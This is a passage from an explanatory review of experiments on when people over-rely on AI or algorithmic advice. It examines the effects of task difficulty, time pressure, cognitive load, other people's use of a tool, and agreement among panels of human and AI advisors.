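| 3 | Correct half the time, otherwise double the true number | 0.059 | 0.037 (0.004 to 0.071) |

In the second experiment, each participant received advice five times from each of the two sources, and the algorithm had a clear advantage only on hard photographs. Bogert and colleagues estimated the extra weight on hard questions at 0.035 to 0.038 across the three experiments. Each confidence interval almost reaches zero, but three similar results are unlikely to be due to chance.

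However, the effect is small. If someone first guesses 500 people and the advice is 1,000, an extra weight of 0.036 on the advice moves their final answer by 18. Difficulty raised reliance on the crowd's advice by almost four times as much, so most of the extra deference on hard questions was not specific to algorithms. Deferring more was also not a mistake in the first two experiments, because the advice was always correct.

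In the third experiment, people on average gave good advice 0.11 more weight than bad advice when it came from the crowd, and about 0.145 more when it came from the algorithm. They therefore penalised the algorithm more heavily for the same mistake, and do not seem to have trusted it blindly.

People were less able to tell good advice from bad when the photographs were harder, with a coefficient of −0.146 for the combined effect of quality and difficulty. If the researchers coded good advice the same way here as in the other coefficients, good advice had almost no advantage over bad advice on hard photographs. This would make sense, since a crowd of 3,000 is much harder to tell from one of 6,000 than a group of 15 is from one of 30, so a person may be willing to check the advice and still be unable to detect the error.

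In the first experiment, participants who received algorithmic advice also became more confident in their own first guesses than those advised by the crowd, and spent slightly less time on them. The groups did not differ in this way on the first question, before anyone had seen advice. Those advised by the algorithm may have started leaving some of the work to it, though the difference in time was barely significant.

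Some earlier judge-advisor experiments found that difficulty made no difference to people's preference for algorithms, and others found that people relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder. Bogert and colleagues argue that they varied difficulty more strongly and precisely than those experiments did, and controlled for more of the other possible causes. They also expected the most accurate participants to favour the algorithm over the crowd, but found no such pattern.

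More recent accounts also disagree about the effect of difficulty. Raees and Papangelis report in their 2026 review that people without expertise tend to rely more on AI advice as a task becomes more complex, often inappropriately, though researchers often leave difficulty out when they measure reliance. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites an experiment by Toker and Akgun in which people used less AI-generated content as their assignments moved towards higher-order thinking. Unlike counting a crowd, writing has no single right answer to copy. People may also have used less AI text because it was less suitable for those assignments.

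### Time pressure

Under a deadline, checking one case leaves less time for the next. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked participants to play doctors who prescribe medicine to aliens. Each alien had symptoms and its own list of logical rules linking symptoms to medicines. One medicine was best, another worked but addressed fewer symptoms, and the rest were wrong. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. With half a point for the inferior medicine, the AI scored 0.70 on average, while participants working alone scored just under 0.60.

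Some participants saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle. Others had to answer first and could then revise their answer. To create time pressure, the researchers showed a countdown for the whole shift and a timer with a recommended limit of 60 seconds for each alien. The second timer turned red at zero, but participants could carry on.

In the first experiment, 159 participants alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. The researchers defined over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong or inferior recommendations that people followed.

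| When participants saw the advice | Over-reliance without timers | Over-reliance with timers | Seconds per alien without timers | Seconds per alien with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the puzzle | 51% | 56% | 48 | 39 |
| After answering | 37% | 42% | 65 | 56 |

The rise from 51% to 56% was not significant (p = 0.13). But people who had worked one shift against the clock kept working quickly after the timers were removed, which made the two kinds of shift more alike. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that gave 316 participants one 20-minute session each, with or without timers. People who saw the recommendation with the puzzle over-relied significantly more under time pressure (p = 0.008). Under time pressure they also over-relied more than people who answered first, a difference that was not significant without timers. This fits the idea that pressure increases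 deference most when accepting the recommendation is the easiest response.

The extra deference did not necessarily make participants worse doctors. In the first experiment, those who saw the advice with the puzzle averaged 0.74 points per alien without timers and 0.72 with timers, but they worked faster with timers. At those average scores and speeds, they would earn about 4.6 points in five minutes without timers and 5.5 with them. A doctor with a long queue could also help more patients by checking less, unless the few additional errors were very harmful.

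Swaroop and colleagues suggest that people may start from the AI's answer and adjust it as they think, and that a deadline stops them before they have adjusted enough. People could then over-rely on the AI without deciding to skip checking. They cite a study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people given more time relied more on their own knowledge. Participants who over-relied also tended to do so throughout a session, with or without timers, so time pressure seems to act on habits that already differ between people.

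The effect of a deadline is less predictable when people answer before seeing the advice. Swaroop and colleagues report that Cao and colleagues found deadlines sometimes increased reliance and sometimes reduced it, depending on the task and on when in the decision the pressure began. Pressure while people are forming their own answer may make them less sure of it and more likely to rely on the advice, whereas pressure afterwards gives them less time to consider the advice.

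Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling users' algorithm trust*, varied both time pressure and cognitive load. They first asked 488 people about 24 tasks that an algorithm might perform, and chose weight estimation, which people regarded as objective and for which they trusted humans and algorithms about equally. In an experiment with 51 college students, time pressure increased trust in the algorithm as measured by the students' choices, but lowered the trust they reported afterwards. A further study with 54 people again found that time pressure mattered. The students seem to have used the algorithm because they were short of time, despite being less confident in it. A trust questionnaire could therefore misrepresent how much people defer.

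*Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a student thesis from Radboud University, found no effect of time pressure on how often people followed advice. Its 71 participants played a simplified trust game in which they saw another player's last three moves and decided whether to go in or stay out. They believed that their advice came from ChatGPT in half the rounds and from another participant in the rest. They followed it about 41% or 42% of the time, with or without a timer and regardless of its supposed source (p = .999 for the effect of the timer).

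This result counts against the claim that time pressure generally increases deference, especially since participants saw the advice before choosing. However, the timed rounds always came last, so practice or boredom could have hidden an effect. The sample was also smaller than the 104 people Voorter had calculated were needed, and the timer could still have lowered the rate by about six percentage points or raised it by about five. Because there were only two options, people could match the advice 42% of the time while ignoring it. If the advice had little influence even without a timer, adding one could not have changed much.

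### Competing tasks and mental effort

Like time pressure, having several tasks at once adds to cognitive load. Human-factors researchers, who have mostly studied operators with several tasks, use the word "complacency" for monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey for the finding that complacency grows when operators have several tasks and when the system's reliability stays constant. An operator with three displays, unlike an operator with only one, has to take attention from something else to check the automation. The operator also has little reason to check a system that never seems to change.

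Experiments that add a mental task do not always show the same result. Yang and colleagues imposed load separately from time pressure, and according to Voorter, they had people memorise sequences. The load had no significant effect on whether students adopted the advice, but with 51 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The students were also estimating an object's weight, which people can do little to check except look again, so the memory task may have had little checking to disrupt.

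*Interplay of AI and Expert Advice*, a master's thesis from HEC Montréal (Kounna, 2024), found that higher cognitive load was associated with a lower chance of adopting a recommendation (odds ratio 0.911, p = 0.049), contrary to Kounna's prediction. Thirty people used what they believed was a film-streaming service that had learned their tastes. They saw 120 films, each with one recommendation from an AI and one from experts, and decided whether to add each film to a watchlist. Kounna used an eye tracker to measure how much their pupils widened, a common sign of mental effort.

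Kounna suggests that people under load may become more sceptical, or may reject a recommendation when deciding whether to trust it would take too much effort. But she measured load instead of assigning it, so something else, such as conflicting advice, may have caused both the effort and the rejections. Participants adopted recommendations 69% of the time when the AI and the experts agreed and 32% of the time when they disagreed, and disagreement was also associated with greater effort. Differences in brightness between film posters could also have affected pupil size. The p-value was only just below 0.05 in a study that tested many relationships, and Kounna found no significant evidence that load explained the effects of agreement, source labels or explanations.

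The load in Kounna's study also came largely from the choice and the advice, so participants who struggled to reconcile two recommendations were at least thinking about them. The registrar's load comes from his other patients, who keep him from thinking about the recommendation at all. Kounna's participants may have reached a similar point by the end, when they were deciding much faster than at the start. She suspects that they had begun to judge the films by their posters and pay less attention to the recommendations. If so, the tired participants stopped following the advice as well as checking it.

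## Following an algorithm because other people use it

A person with no time to check a recommendation can still notice whether other people follow it. The resident in the hospital example accepted the diagnosis because three colleagues had signed off on it. He might also have trusted the software more if he had known that every other hospital in the region used it. The bandwagon effect can influence both the decision to adopt a tool and the separate decision to accept one of its answers.

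### How a tool becomes popular

A hospital manager who cannot test diagnostic software herself may assume that the hospitals already using it tested it first, and buy it for that reason. The next manager then sees one more customer, although, as in an information cascade, the first manager's purchase added no new evidence of the software's quality.

A customer list can mislead even if every customer tested the software, because it leaves out the hospitals that tested it and turned it down. Suppose 30 hospitals run independent tests, each with a two-in-three chance of being right. Ten find the software good and buy it, while 20 find it poor and don't. If good and poor were equally likely at the start, the odds given all 30 results are 1,024 to 1 that the software is poor. A manager who sees only the ten customers, and counts each as a favourable test, will calculate odds of 1,024 to 1 that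 it is good.

Usage figures also reveal little about how people use a tool. If radiologists at 40 hospitals run the software but still read every film themselves, its popularity is not evidence that a registrar can safely accept its output without reading the film.

### Paying for an imperfect helper

*Why trust an algorithm?* (Alexander, Blinder and Zak, 2018) tested how information about other users affects whether people adopt an algorithm. Participants solved mazes against the clock, with a reward for doing well. Before each choice about whether to adopt a helper algorithm, they knew that it was imperfect and that they would have to pay for it. The researchers varied what else participants learned, including the algorithm's accuracy and its previous use by others. They also recorded physiological responses during the task. Bogert's dissertation, *Essays on the Human Propensity to Rely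 on Algorithms* (2021), cites the experiment and gives heart rate as an example of such measures.

Information about previous use had a larger effect on adoption than information about accuracy. This may have been reasonable, even though accuracy is more direct evidence of how good the helper is. Participants had to decide whether the helper was worth its price. To judge that from its accuracy, they would also have had to estimate how often they would go wrong without help and how much each mistake would cost them. If most earlier participants had paid for the helper, it was probably worth paying for, provided that they had not just copied one another.

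Information about other people's use of the algorithm also led to lower cognitive load than information about its accuracy. This does not show that load makes people more likely to follow others, because the researchers measured load as an outcome and did not vary it.

People who adopted the helper without any information about it showed little mental engagement with the maze. Those who used it after learning about others' use were more engaged and performed better. In this experiment, following others did not lead to inattention like the registrar's. Perhaps knowing that others had used the helper settled whether to buy it, leaving more attention for the maze. However, participants chose whether to adopt the helper, so those who paid for one they knew nothing about may have been the keenest to hand over the work. This could explain some of the difference.

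### Counting the same advice twice

Other people's agreement with an AI's answer is weaker evidence that the answer is right if they got it from the AI. Suppose a doctor's own reading points to diagnosis B, but two colleagues both say A. The two diagnoses are equally likely at the start, and every source, including the AI, is right two times in three. An independent opinion for A doubles the odds of A, and the doctor's own reading halves them. If the colleagues judged independently, the odds are 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1 in favour of A, and the doctor should defer. If both colleagues repeated the same AI's answer, they count as one opinion, so the odds are 2 × ½, or even, and she has no reason to prefer their answer to her own.

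The gap widens as more colleagues agree.

| Colleagues who say A | Odds for A if they judged independently | Odds for A if all repeated one AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 5 | 16 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 10 | 512 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The doctor may make a further mistake if she has seen the AI's recommendation herself. If two colleagues and the AI all favor A, she might count three separate opinions and put the odds of A at 4 to 1, when they are still even.

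Real colleagues probably repeat the AI in some cases and judge for themselves in others. Suppose the AI says A, and each colleague has an even chance of repeating it or judging independently. A colleague will then say A with probability 5/6 if A is correct and 4/6 if B is correct, so each agreement multiplies the odds for A by only 1.25. If the AI and both colleagues say A but the doctor's own reading is B, the odds for A are about 1.6 to 1. Disagreement with the AI is stronger evidence than agreement because only a colleague who judged independently would contradict it, so a colleague who says B still halves the odds for A.

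People seem to make some allowance for this. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators*, asked participants whether health headlines were real or fake. People judging most of these headlines alone were right only 50% to 60% of the time. Participants saw the verdicts of three, five or seven earlier participants, and a verdict that the researchers had invented and attributed to an expert. Some also saw an AI's verdict, which the earlier participants in their group had seen too. The AI was always right in the first two experiments, and right 80% or 55% of the time in the third. The main analyses covered 782 people.

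The AI influenced participants both directly and through their peers. The majority of earlier participants were more likely to be right when the AI's verdict was correct and less likely when it was wrong. Their verdicts then influenced later participants, so the crowd's apparent opinion partly reflected the AI's.

A correct majority among their peers made participants more accurate in all three experiments. When the AI agreed with that majority, the estimated effect of the majority was smaller by 37%, 24% and 25% respectively, measured in log-odds. The researchers could test disagreement between the AI and the majority only in the third experiment, where they found no significant reduction. Lu, Li and colleagues suggest that participants realised their peers might have copied the AI, which would explain this pattern. Participants may also have needed their peers less once the AI had given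 them the same answer. It is hard to tell whether they discounted their peers' answers enough, since that depends on how many peers would have reached the same verdict without the AI.

Lu, Li and colleagues propose that platforms could make accurate AI verdicts more influential by displaying how many people agree with them. If those people had seen the verdict first, the number would partly reflect the AI's influence, and readers would be counting the same advice twice. Displaying the number would also make wrong verdicts more persuasive, and participants were poor at telling wrong verdicts from right ones. The researchers warn that bots could create artificial social influence.

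### Second opinions from peers

The double-counting problem does not arise if the peers have not seen the AI's answer. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked 34 online workers to judge, without an AI's help, whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. In the first of three experiments, 428 other people judged the same reviews with a recommendation from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Some saw only the recommendation. Others also saw one worker's opinion on each review, which matched the recommendation on 77%, 51% or 30% of reviews, depending on the group.

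Second opinions reduced over-reliance in all three groups, but they also made people reject more correct recommendations. When the second opinions came from the peers who agreed with the AI most often, the share of wrong recommendations people followed fell by about 12 percentage points, and the share of correct ones they rejected rose by about 6 points. With changes of that size, second opinions would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time. This AI was right 75% of the time, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

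An exploratory analysis separated the reviews on which the peer agreed with the AI from those on which the peer disagreed with it. The table shows the estimates as probabilities for a typical participant and review, again with the peers who agreed with the AI most often.

| Chance of following the AI | No peer opinion | Peer agrees with AI | Peer disagrees with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 87% | 83% | 67% |
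| AI is wrong | 79% | 71% | 55% |

A peer's agreement did not make people more likely to follow the AI. The fall from 87% to 83% was not significant, but the fall from 79% to 71% was. A peer's disagreement reduced reliance substantially, whether the AI was right or wrong.

If participants suspected that the peers had copied the AI, that could explain why agreement had no positive effect, but not why it had a negative one, because a peer who always copies the AI gives people no reason to trust it less. Lu, Wang and Yin suggest that participants may have used the overall rate of agreement to estimate the AI's accuracy. Participants who had seen peers contradict the AI on other reviews might then trust it less even when a peer agreed with it.

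These results count against the idea that any endorsement from another person increases deference. But a single peer is a weak test of the bandwagon effect, and people already followed the AI so often that reliance had little room to rise. The experiment also did not vary how many people agreed with the AI on a given review, so it cannot show whether ten endorsements would have increased reliance.

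In a second experiment with 516 people, the effects were similar when the researchers attributed the same opinions to another AI. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions.

In the third experiment, with 336 people, participants could request a peer's opinion. Only 34% ever did so when the peers on offer were those who agreed with the AI most often, and 39% when they were those who agreed least. The researchers compared 31 people who had consulted the peers who agreed most with similar people who could not consult anyone. Those who consulted peers followed 47% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 61% for the others, and did not reject significantly more of the right ones. People who asked even once had less education and less knowledge of programming than those who never did. The researchers accounted for such differences when matching people, but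 they could not account for anything they had not measured, such as how suspicious someone already was of the AI.

### A favourable crowd against a critical expert

In those experiments, peers had the same task as the participant. A crowd's opinion can also appear as a website rating, next to the recommendation of an expert or an AI. In *When expert recommendation contradicts peer opinion*, Wang, Molina and Sundar (2020) showed each participant a screenshot from a website that rated photos for business profiles. The expert's review always contradicted the rating from other users. The researchers varied whether the review was positive or negative, whether the expert was a human or an AI, and whether the expert came from the participant's own country, a different one or an unspecified one.

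Penn State's *AI advice as influential as humans', but positive crowd opinion still overpowers* reports that the study had 353 participants and that AI experts were as influential as human ones. When other users liked the photo, a negative review from either kind of expert did not change people's opinion. Sundar suggested that the bandwagon effect can sometimes outweigh a human or AI expert's opinion.

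However, experts who liked a photo did influence participants, even when other users had rated it poorly. If people had simply followed the crowd, they should have resisted those experts too. The favourable opinion had more influence whether it came from the crowd or the expert. Because the two always disagreed, the experiment cannot clearly distinguish the influence of a crowd from a general preference for favourable opinions. It does give some reason to doubt that an AI's recommendation will automatically outweigh other people's opinions.

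A negative review from a human expert had more influence when the expert shared the participant's nationality than when the website gave no nationality, but an AI's supposed nationality made no difference. People may respond to a human critic partly as a fellow member of their group, which is closer to normative influence. However, participants might also have thought the reviewer's nationality was relevant to judging how a photo would look to local employers.

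### Taste and counting

People have good reason to follow a crowd more on questions of taste than on questions of fact. A profile photo works if viewers like it, so their reactions partly determine whether it is a good choice. If 80 of 100 users like a photo, the next viewer probably will too. The users' rating already records some of the reactions that an algorithm has to predict. People may also gain socially from sharing others' tastes, as Leibenstein's buyers did when they bought what was fashionable.

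The number of people in a photograph is a matter of fact. Averaging thousands of guesses cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that most people share. If nearly everyone underestimates large crowds, the average will be too low. A developer can test a counting algorithm against true counts and correct it, so people may reasonably trust it more than the average guess. In matters of taste, an algorithm's advantage is less obvious unless it uses information about the particular person. A viewer with unusual preferences may do better with recommendations based on those preferences than with a film's average rating.

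Bogert cites a 1998 finding by Tan and colleagues that majorities influence people more on matters of preference than on problems with a correct answer. His own experiments partly fit this distinction. Participants who favoured the algorithm over a crowd when counting people showed no such preference in a later experiment on writing captions.

In the caption experiment, 419 people each captioned ten images, writing accurate captions for landscapes and funny ones for cartoons. Participants then saw a suggested caption, which Bogert attributed either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 pictures or to a crowd of 5,000 people. He had actually written the landscape captions himself, and the cartoon captions had won a contest in *The New Yorker*. The label had no significant effect on how much participants adopted the suggestion (p = 0.45), and this did not change when the task was harder (p = 0.99).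 People who were less confident in their own first caption relied more on the suggestion, whichever label it had.

Bogert had expected people to prefer the crowd's captions. They did not, although the algorithm lost its advantage in this task. The multiple-choice format may have hidden a difference, because some answers required participants to type a new caption, and some people may have chosen other answers just to avoid typing.

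Crowds influence judgments of fact as well as taste. In the third experiment on health headlines, a correct rather than an incorrect peer majority had an estimated effect of 1.88 in log-odds, compared with 1.11 for a correct rather than an incorrect AI verdict. Some of the peers' apparent influence may have come from the headlines themselves, since a headline that earlier participants judged correctly was probably easier for later ones too. Even so, participants did not ignore the crowd once they had an AI's answer.

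### Testing the two influences together

The bandwagon effect and cognitive load could each increase deference without affecting the other. Suppose that showing people how many others use a tool raises adoption from 40% to 50% when they have nothing else to do. If it raises adoption from 50% to 60% when they are overloaded, the two effects add up. A rise from 50% to 70% would mean that load strengthens the bandwagon effect. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to vary both the load and whether people see how many others use the tool.

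A limited search found no experiment that varied both other people's use of an algorithm and participants' cognitive load. Several came close:

- *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) compared the influence of humans and AI systems on moral decisions. It measured cognitive load with a questionnaire and found no significant difference between the sources, but it did not assign people to different levels of load.
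- *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AI systems, likewise treated load as something to measure afterwards.
- *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) set out to vary time limits, financial pressure and AI explanations while people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Other people's use of the AI was not among the things it varied.
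- *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that pathologists' average weight on an AI's advice was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. These appear to be the same 560 assessments that Rosbach and colleagues analysed, so they are not independent evidence, and they concern time pressure alone.

High cognitive load could plausibly strengthen the bandwagon effect. People can see at a glance that 10,000 others use a tool, but working out how many of them tested it takes thought. A busy doctor may notice that two colleagues agree with the AI but not ask whether they had seen its answer first. Lu, Wang and Yin also suggest that people who constantly receive second opinions may use them as a shortcut to save mental effort.

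Other people's opinions can also add to the work of deciding. In Lu, Wang and Yin's first experiment, people took longer to decide when they saw opinions from peers who often disagreed with the AI, and someone short of time might ignore such opinions. By contrast, Alexander and colleagues found lower load when they told people about others' use of the algorithm. This may be because knowing that others have used an algorithm helps with a single choice, whereas a second opinion on every case gives people one more answer to compare with their own. People under high load might therefore respond more to a simple count of users and less to opinions they have to weigh case by case.

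## When AI systems are among the advisors who agree

Suppose the resident in the hospital example sees three signatures under the pneumonia diagnosis, and two of them belong to AI systems from different companies. If the systems have good records and tend to make different mistakes, he has as much reason to follow them as to follow two doctors. But he has little reason to fear their disapproval. A majority that includes AI systems might therefore have the informational influence of a human majority without its normative influence.

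Earlier experiments partly support this. When robots or on-screen characters replaced the confederates in Asch's line task, people generally did not conform unless the figures looked or behaved like humans, but they did follow computers and robots on difficult tasks. Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, point out that AI at work rarely has a face and usually appears as a number or a flag beside an option. They therefore tested AI advisors that were little more than a label.

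### Weighing human and AI advisors with equal records

In the researchers' first study, 60 people from the United States played an assistant physician and decided whether each of 52 patients had appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation of the lower bowel. Participants learned the patient's symptom and the diagnoses of one to three clinicians, some human and some AI. Vomiting pointed to appendicitis and abdominal pain to diverticulitis, and each symptom indicated the correct diagnosis two times in three. The researchers told participants that every clinician was also right two times in three and had independent information. Participants chose a diagnosis and stated the probability that it was correct. They earned 2 pence for a correct diagnosis and another 3 pence if the stated probability was within five percentage points of the true probability.

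As in the cascade model, each piece of evidence should double the odds of the diagnosis it favours. Zhong and colleagues took logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition, and gave each source a weight:

log-odds of appendicitis = b + w(own) × E(own) + w(human) × E(human) + w(AI) × E(AI)

E(human) is the evidence from the human clinicians. Each one who says appendicitis adds ln 2, or about 0.69, and each one who says diverticulitis subtracts the same amount. E(AI) works the same way for the AI clinicians, and E(own) for the symptom. The constant b accounts for a general leaning towards one diagnosis. A person who follows Bayes' rule exactly gives every source a weight of 1. A weight of 0 means ignoring a source, and a weight of 2 means counting it twice.

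The researchers estimated the weights from the probabilities that participants stated. Each weight can be converted into an accuracy, which is how accurate a perfect Bayesian would have to believe the source was to give it that weight.

| Source | Estimated weight | Accuracy implied by the weight | Stated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 1.41 | 73% | 67% |
| Human clinician | 1.00 | 67% | 67% |
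| AI clinician | 0.87 | 65% | 67% |

Participants gave the most weight to their own evidence, as did some of the people who broke cascades. They also gave human advice more weight than AI advice, by about 0.14 (p = 0.007). The gap is small, since about eight AI clinicians would move the average participant as far as seven human ones. Differences between participants were much larger, with a standard deviation of about 0.73 in the weight they gave AI advice.

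The gap is clearest when humans and AI systems disagree. Suppose the symptom and one human clinician point to appendicitis, while two AI clinicians say diverticulitis, so the evidence is evenly balanced. With the estimated weights and without b, the log-odds of appendicitis are 0.69 × (1.41 + 1.00 − 2 × 0.87), or 0.46, which is a probability of 61%. If one AI clinician agrees with the symptom and two human clinicians disagree, the probability is 55%. In these two kinds of cases, participants' average confidence in the diagnosis that matched the symptom was 59% and 54%, respectively, and they chose it 69% and 57% of the time.

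Across all comparisons of this kind, participants chose the diagnosis that matched the symptom 84% of the time when human clinicians supported it and 78% when AI clinicians did (p = 0.004). When two clinicians agreed with the symptom and nobody disagreed, participants chose the matching diagnosis 89% of the time, whether the clinicians were human or AI. Many participants were already almost certain in these cases, which left little room for a difference.

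### Whether the extra weight is normative

Zhong and colleagues describe the extra weight on human advice as normative influence, which they define as giving more weight to one of two equally accurate sources when there is no overt social pressure. This is quite different from the locum's worry about contradicting his team, because the participants answered alone, about imaginary patients, and no clinician would learn what they decided.

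Participants may also have doubted that the AI clinicians were as accurate as the researchers said. Someone who believes that an AI is right 65% of the time and follows Bayes' rule will give it a weight of 0.87. The model estimates only one weight for each source, and that weight could reflect either a social preference or a belief about accuracy. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. It would have helped to ask participants how accurate they thought each kind of clinician was.

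Another suggested explanation is that participants may have seen several AI clinicians as a single entity. A careful person would then give each AI less weight, to avoid counting the same advice twice. This explanation does not apply when one human and one AI disagree. In those cases, participants sided with the symptom somewhat more often when the human supported it than when the AI did (87% versus 81%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

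Zhong and colleagues' other main conclusion is that human and AI advisors have equal informational influence. Failing to find a difference would not establish this, so they used an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference falls within limits chosen by the researchers. They first set the limit at 0.425 standard deviations, based on typical effects in social psychology, then doubled it to 0.85 because they were testing an interaction, which is harder to estimate with a fixed sample. On the experiment's scale, the doubled limits were −0.204 and 0.204, and the 90% confidence interval ran from −0.197 to 0.068. The result would have failed the test with the original limit, and Zhong and colleagues say that it rules out only a large difference.

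The two conclusions are also hard to tell apart. If people give AI advice less weight, the same evidence changes their judgments less when it comes from an AI, and weaker informational influence would have the same effect.

### When the advisors differ in accuracy

In the second study, 50 people diagnosed 72 patients. In every case, three clinicians of one kind disagreed with one of the other kind, such as three AI systems against one human. A bar chart showed each clinician's accuracy, which ranged from little better than chance to 99%. The evidence from each clinician was now calculated as ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), which gave more weight to more accurate clinicians.

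In one case, three AI clinicians who were each right 65% of the time diagnosed diverticulitis. A human clinician and the symptom, each right 55% of the time, pointed to appendicitis. The odds of diverticulitis are (65/35)³ divided by (55/45)², or about 4.3 to 1, a probability of 81%.

Participants responded much less to the evidence than this. The estimated weights were 0.72 for the symptom and 0.30 each for human and AI advice, so the extra weight on human advice had disappeared (p = 0.973). If we leave out the general preference for appendicitis, a person with those weights would put the probability of diverticulitis in this case at only 59%.

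A majority of AI systems was as influential as a majority of humans. When the three clinicians who agreed were individually more accurate than the one who disagreed, participants followed them 75% of the time, whether they were human or AI. When the three were less accurate, participants followed them 32% of the time if they were human and 31% if they were AI, so participants were clearly considering accuracy as well as numbers. Following the less accurate majority was sometimes only a small mistake. If three clinicians are each right 55% of the time and the lone dissenter is right 70% of the time, the odds favour the dissenter by only 1.3 to 1.

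Participants seem to have noticed which side had better support but paid little attention to how much better it was. They chose the likelier diagnosis in 68% of cases whether its probability was 56% or 99%, and their confidence in it rose only from 62% to 68%. The overall relationship between confidence and the strength of the evidence was not significant (p = 0.08). These figures only weakly support Zhong and colleagues' claim that the second study replicated the informational influence they found in the first.

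Zhong and colleagues suggest that keeping track of varying accuracy increased participants' cognitive load, which made them underweight everything they saw. That is possible, but the researchers did not vary load, and the second study also had different participants, more cases, a longer session and a majority in every case. They offer two other explanations for why the preference for humans disappeared. The charts may have drawn attention to accuracy and away from who was giving the advice. Or participants in the first study, who learned the accuracy only once, may have lost track of it and judged advice by its source instead.

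The low weights might also reflect how people read high percentages. On the log-odds scale, advice that is right 99% of the time counts for more than six times as much as advice that is right two-thirds of the time. Someone who treats a 99% accurate clinician as only 90% accurate gives that clinician a weight of just 0.48. People could easily make this mistake without being under high cognitive load.

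The weights on advice fell by about two thirds between the studies, while the weight on the symptom fell by half. If load caused this change, it reduced deference, which would fit the earlier argument that load can make people who already have an answer ignore advice.

### Panels made up entirely of AI systems

In the second study, Zhong and colleagues always included a human when several AI systems gave advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports on panels of one, three or five AI systems with no human member. In the main experiment, 260 online workers in Japan each made 50 predictions for one of three tasks: whether a person in the United States earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to see a partner again. Each time, they answered, read each AI's prediction and explanation in turn, and answered again.

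Each AI was a decision tree, a program that classifies a case by applying a series of tests. Each was correct on 35 of the 50 cases (70%), and a language model put their reasons into ordinary sentences. On their own, participants were correct about 64% of the time.

On the income task, average accuracy was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three (p = 0.012). On the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64% with one AI to 68% with three (p = 0.002). Five AI systems were not significantly better than one on either task, and the number of AI systems made no significant difference to accuracy on the reoffending task. If the systems' errors had been independent, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But the systems had all learned from the same 500 past cases, so their errors were probably correlated, and adding two more may have helped little.

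How often people switched to the majority's answer depended on how much the panel's members agreed. Larger panels did not make people switch significantly more often overall. The table gives the share of initial disagreements in which people switched.

| AI systems in the majority | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2 of 3 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5 of 5 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
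| 4 of 5 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 of 5 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Unanimous panels of five were only slightly more persuasive than unanimous panels of three, much as Asch found that three confederates were about as effective as eight.

The figures also allow a rough test of whether people were simply counting votes. If advisors are independent and equally accurate, Bayes' rule implies that the odds of the majority being right depend only on its margin. Votes of 4 to 1 and 3 to 0 both have a margin of three, and with advisors who are right 70% of the time, both give odds of about 13 to 1. Yet in all three tasks, people switched less often after 4 to 1 than after 3 to 0, and less often after 3 to 2 than after 2 to 1, which both have a margin of one. A dissenting AI therefore seems to have offset more than one of the majority's votes. All six differences go the same way, although different people saw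 the two panel sizes and the researchers did not test these particular differences.

Accuracy improved after advice when the panel split 2 to 1 or 4 to 1, but not when it split 3 to 2. The researchers attribute the poor results after 3-to-2 splits to confusion and information overload. People may have taken dissent as a sign that the case was difficult, and they may have found five explanations harder to reconcile than three. However, participants who saw five AI systems did not report more confusion than those who saw one. On the income task, average confusion ratings were 2.40, 2.41 and 2.43 out of 6 for panels of one, three and five. These ratings cover the whole session, so they might not reflect confusion that arose only in the few closest cases.

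The researchers conclude that a single dissenting opinion relieves the pressure to conform. With panels of three, it clearly reduced over-reliance. On the income task, when the majority was wrong, people who were initially right kept their answer 60% of the time if one AI dissented, compared with 21% if the panel was unanimous. The other tasks showed similar gains. But dissent also made people less willing to follow a majority that was right. On the income task, they followed it 46% of the time when the panel was split and 90% when it was unanimous.

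The case for dissent is weaker with panels of five. In a task on reoffending, one dissenting AI made people less deferential but no better at telling good advice from bad. The share of correct majorities that people followed fell from 68% to 35%, and how often they resisted wrong ones did not change significantly. Their final accuracy on cases where they had first disagreed with the majority fell from 67% to 37%.

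All the results about agreement are also limited because the researchers assigned people to a panel size, but the AI systems' predictions determined which cases had a unanimous panel. Unanimous panels were more accurate than divided ones, so people had good reason to follow them more.

### Pressure or evidence

The researchers argue that participants were both counting votes and conforming. One of their reasons is that accuracy did not keep rising with panel size, as it should if people were aggregating independent votes. But correlated errors among the AI systems, or participants counting votes badly, could also produce that result without any wish for acceptance.

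In a questionnaire, the researchers asked participants more directly whether they had felt pressure from the AI or found it pushy. The average answer in every group was between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. In one of the nine groups, people who had felt more pressure switched significantly more often. In two groups, people who thought the AI was more intelligent than themselves switched more often, which fits informational influence. But the researchers tested 18 such correlations, and chance alone would produce about one significant result. The evidence for either motive is therefore weak, though slightly stronger for informational influence.

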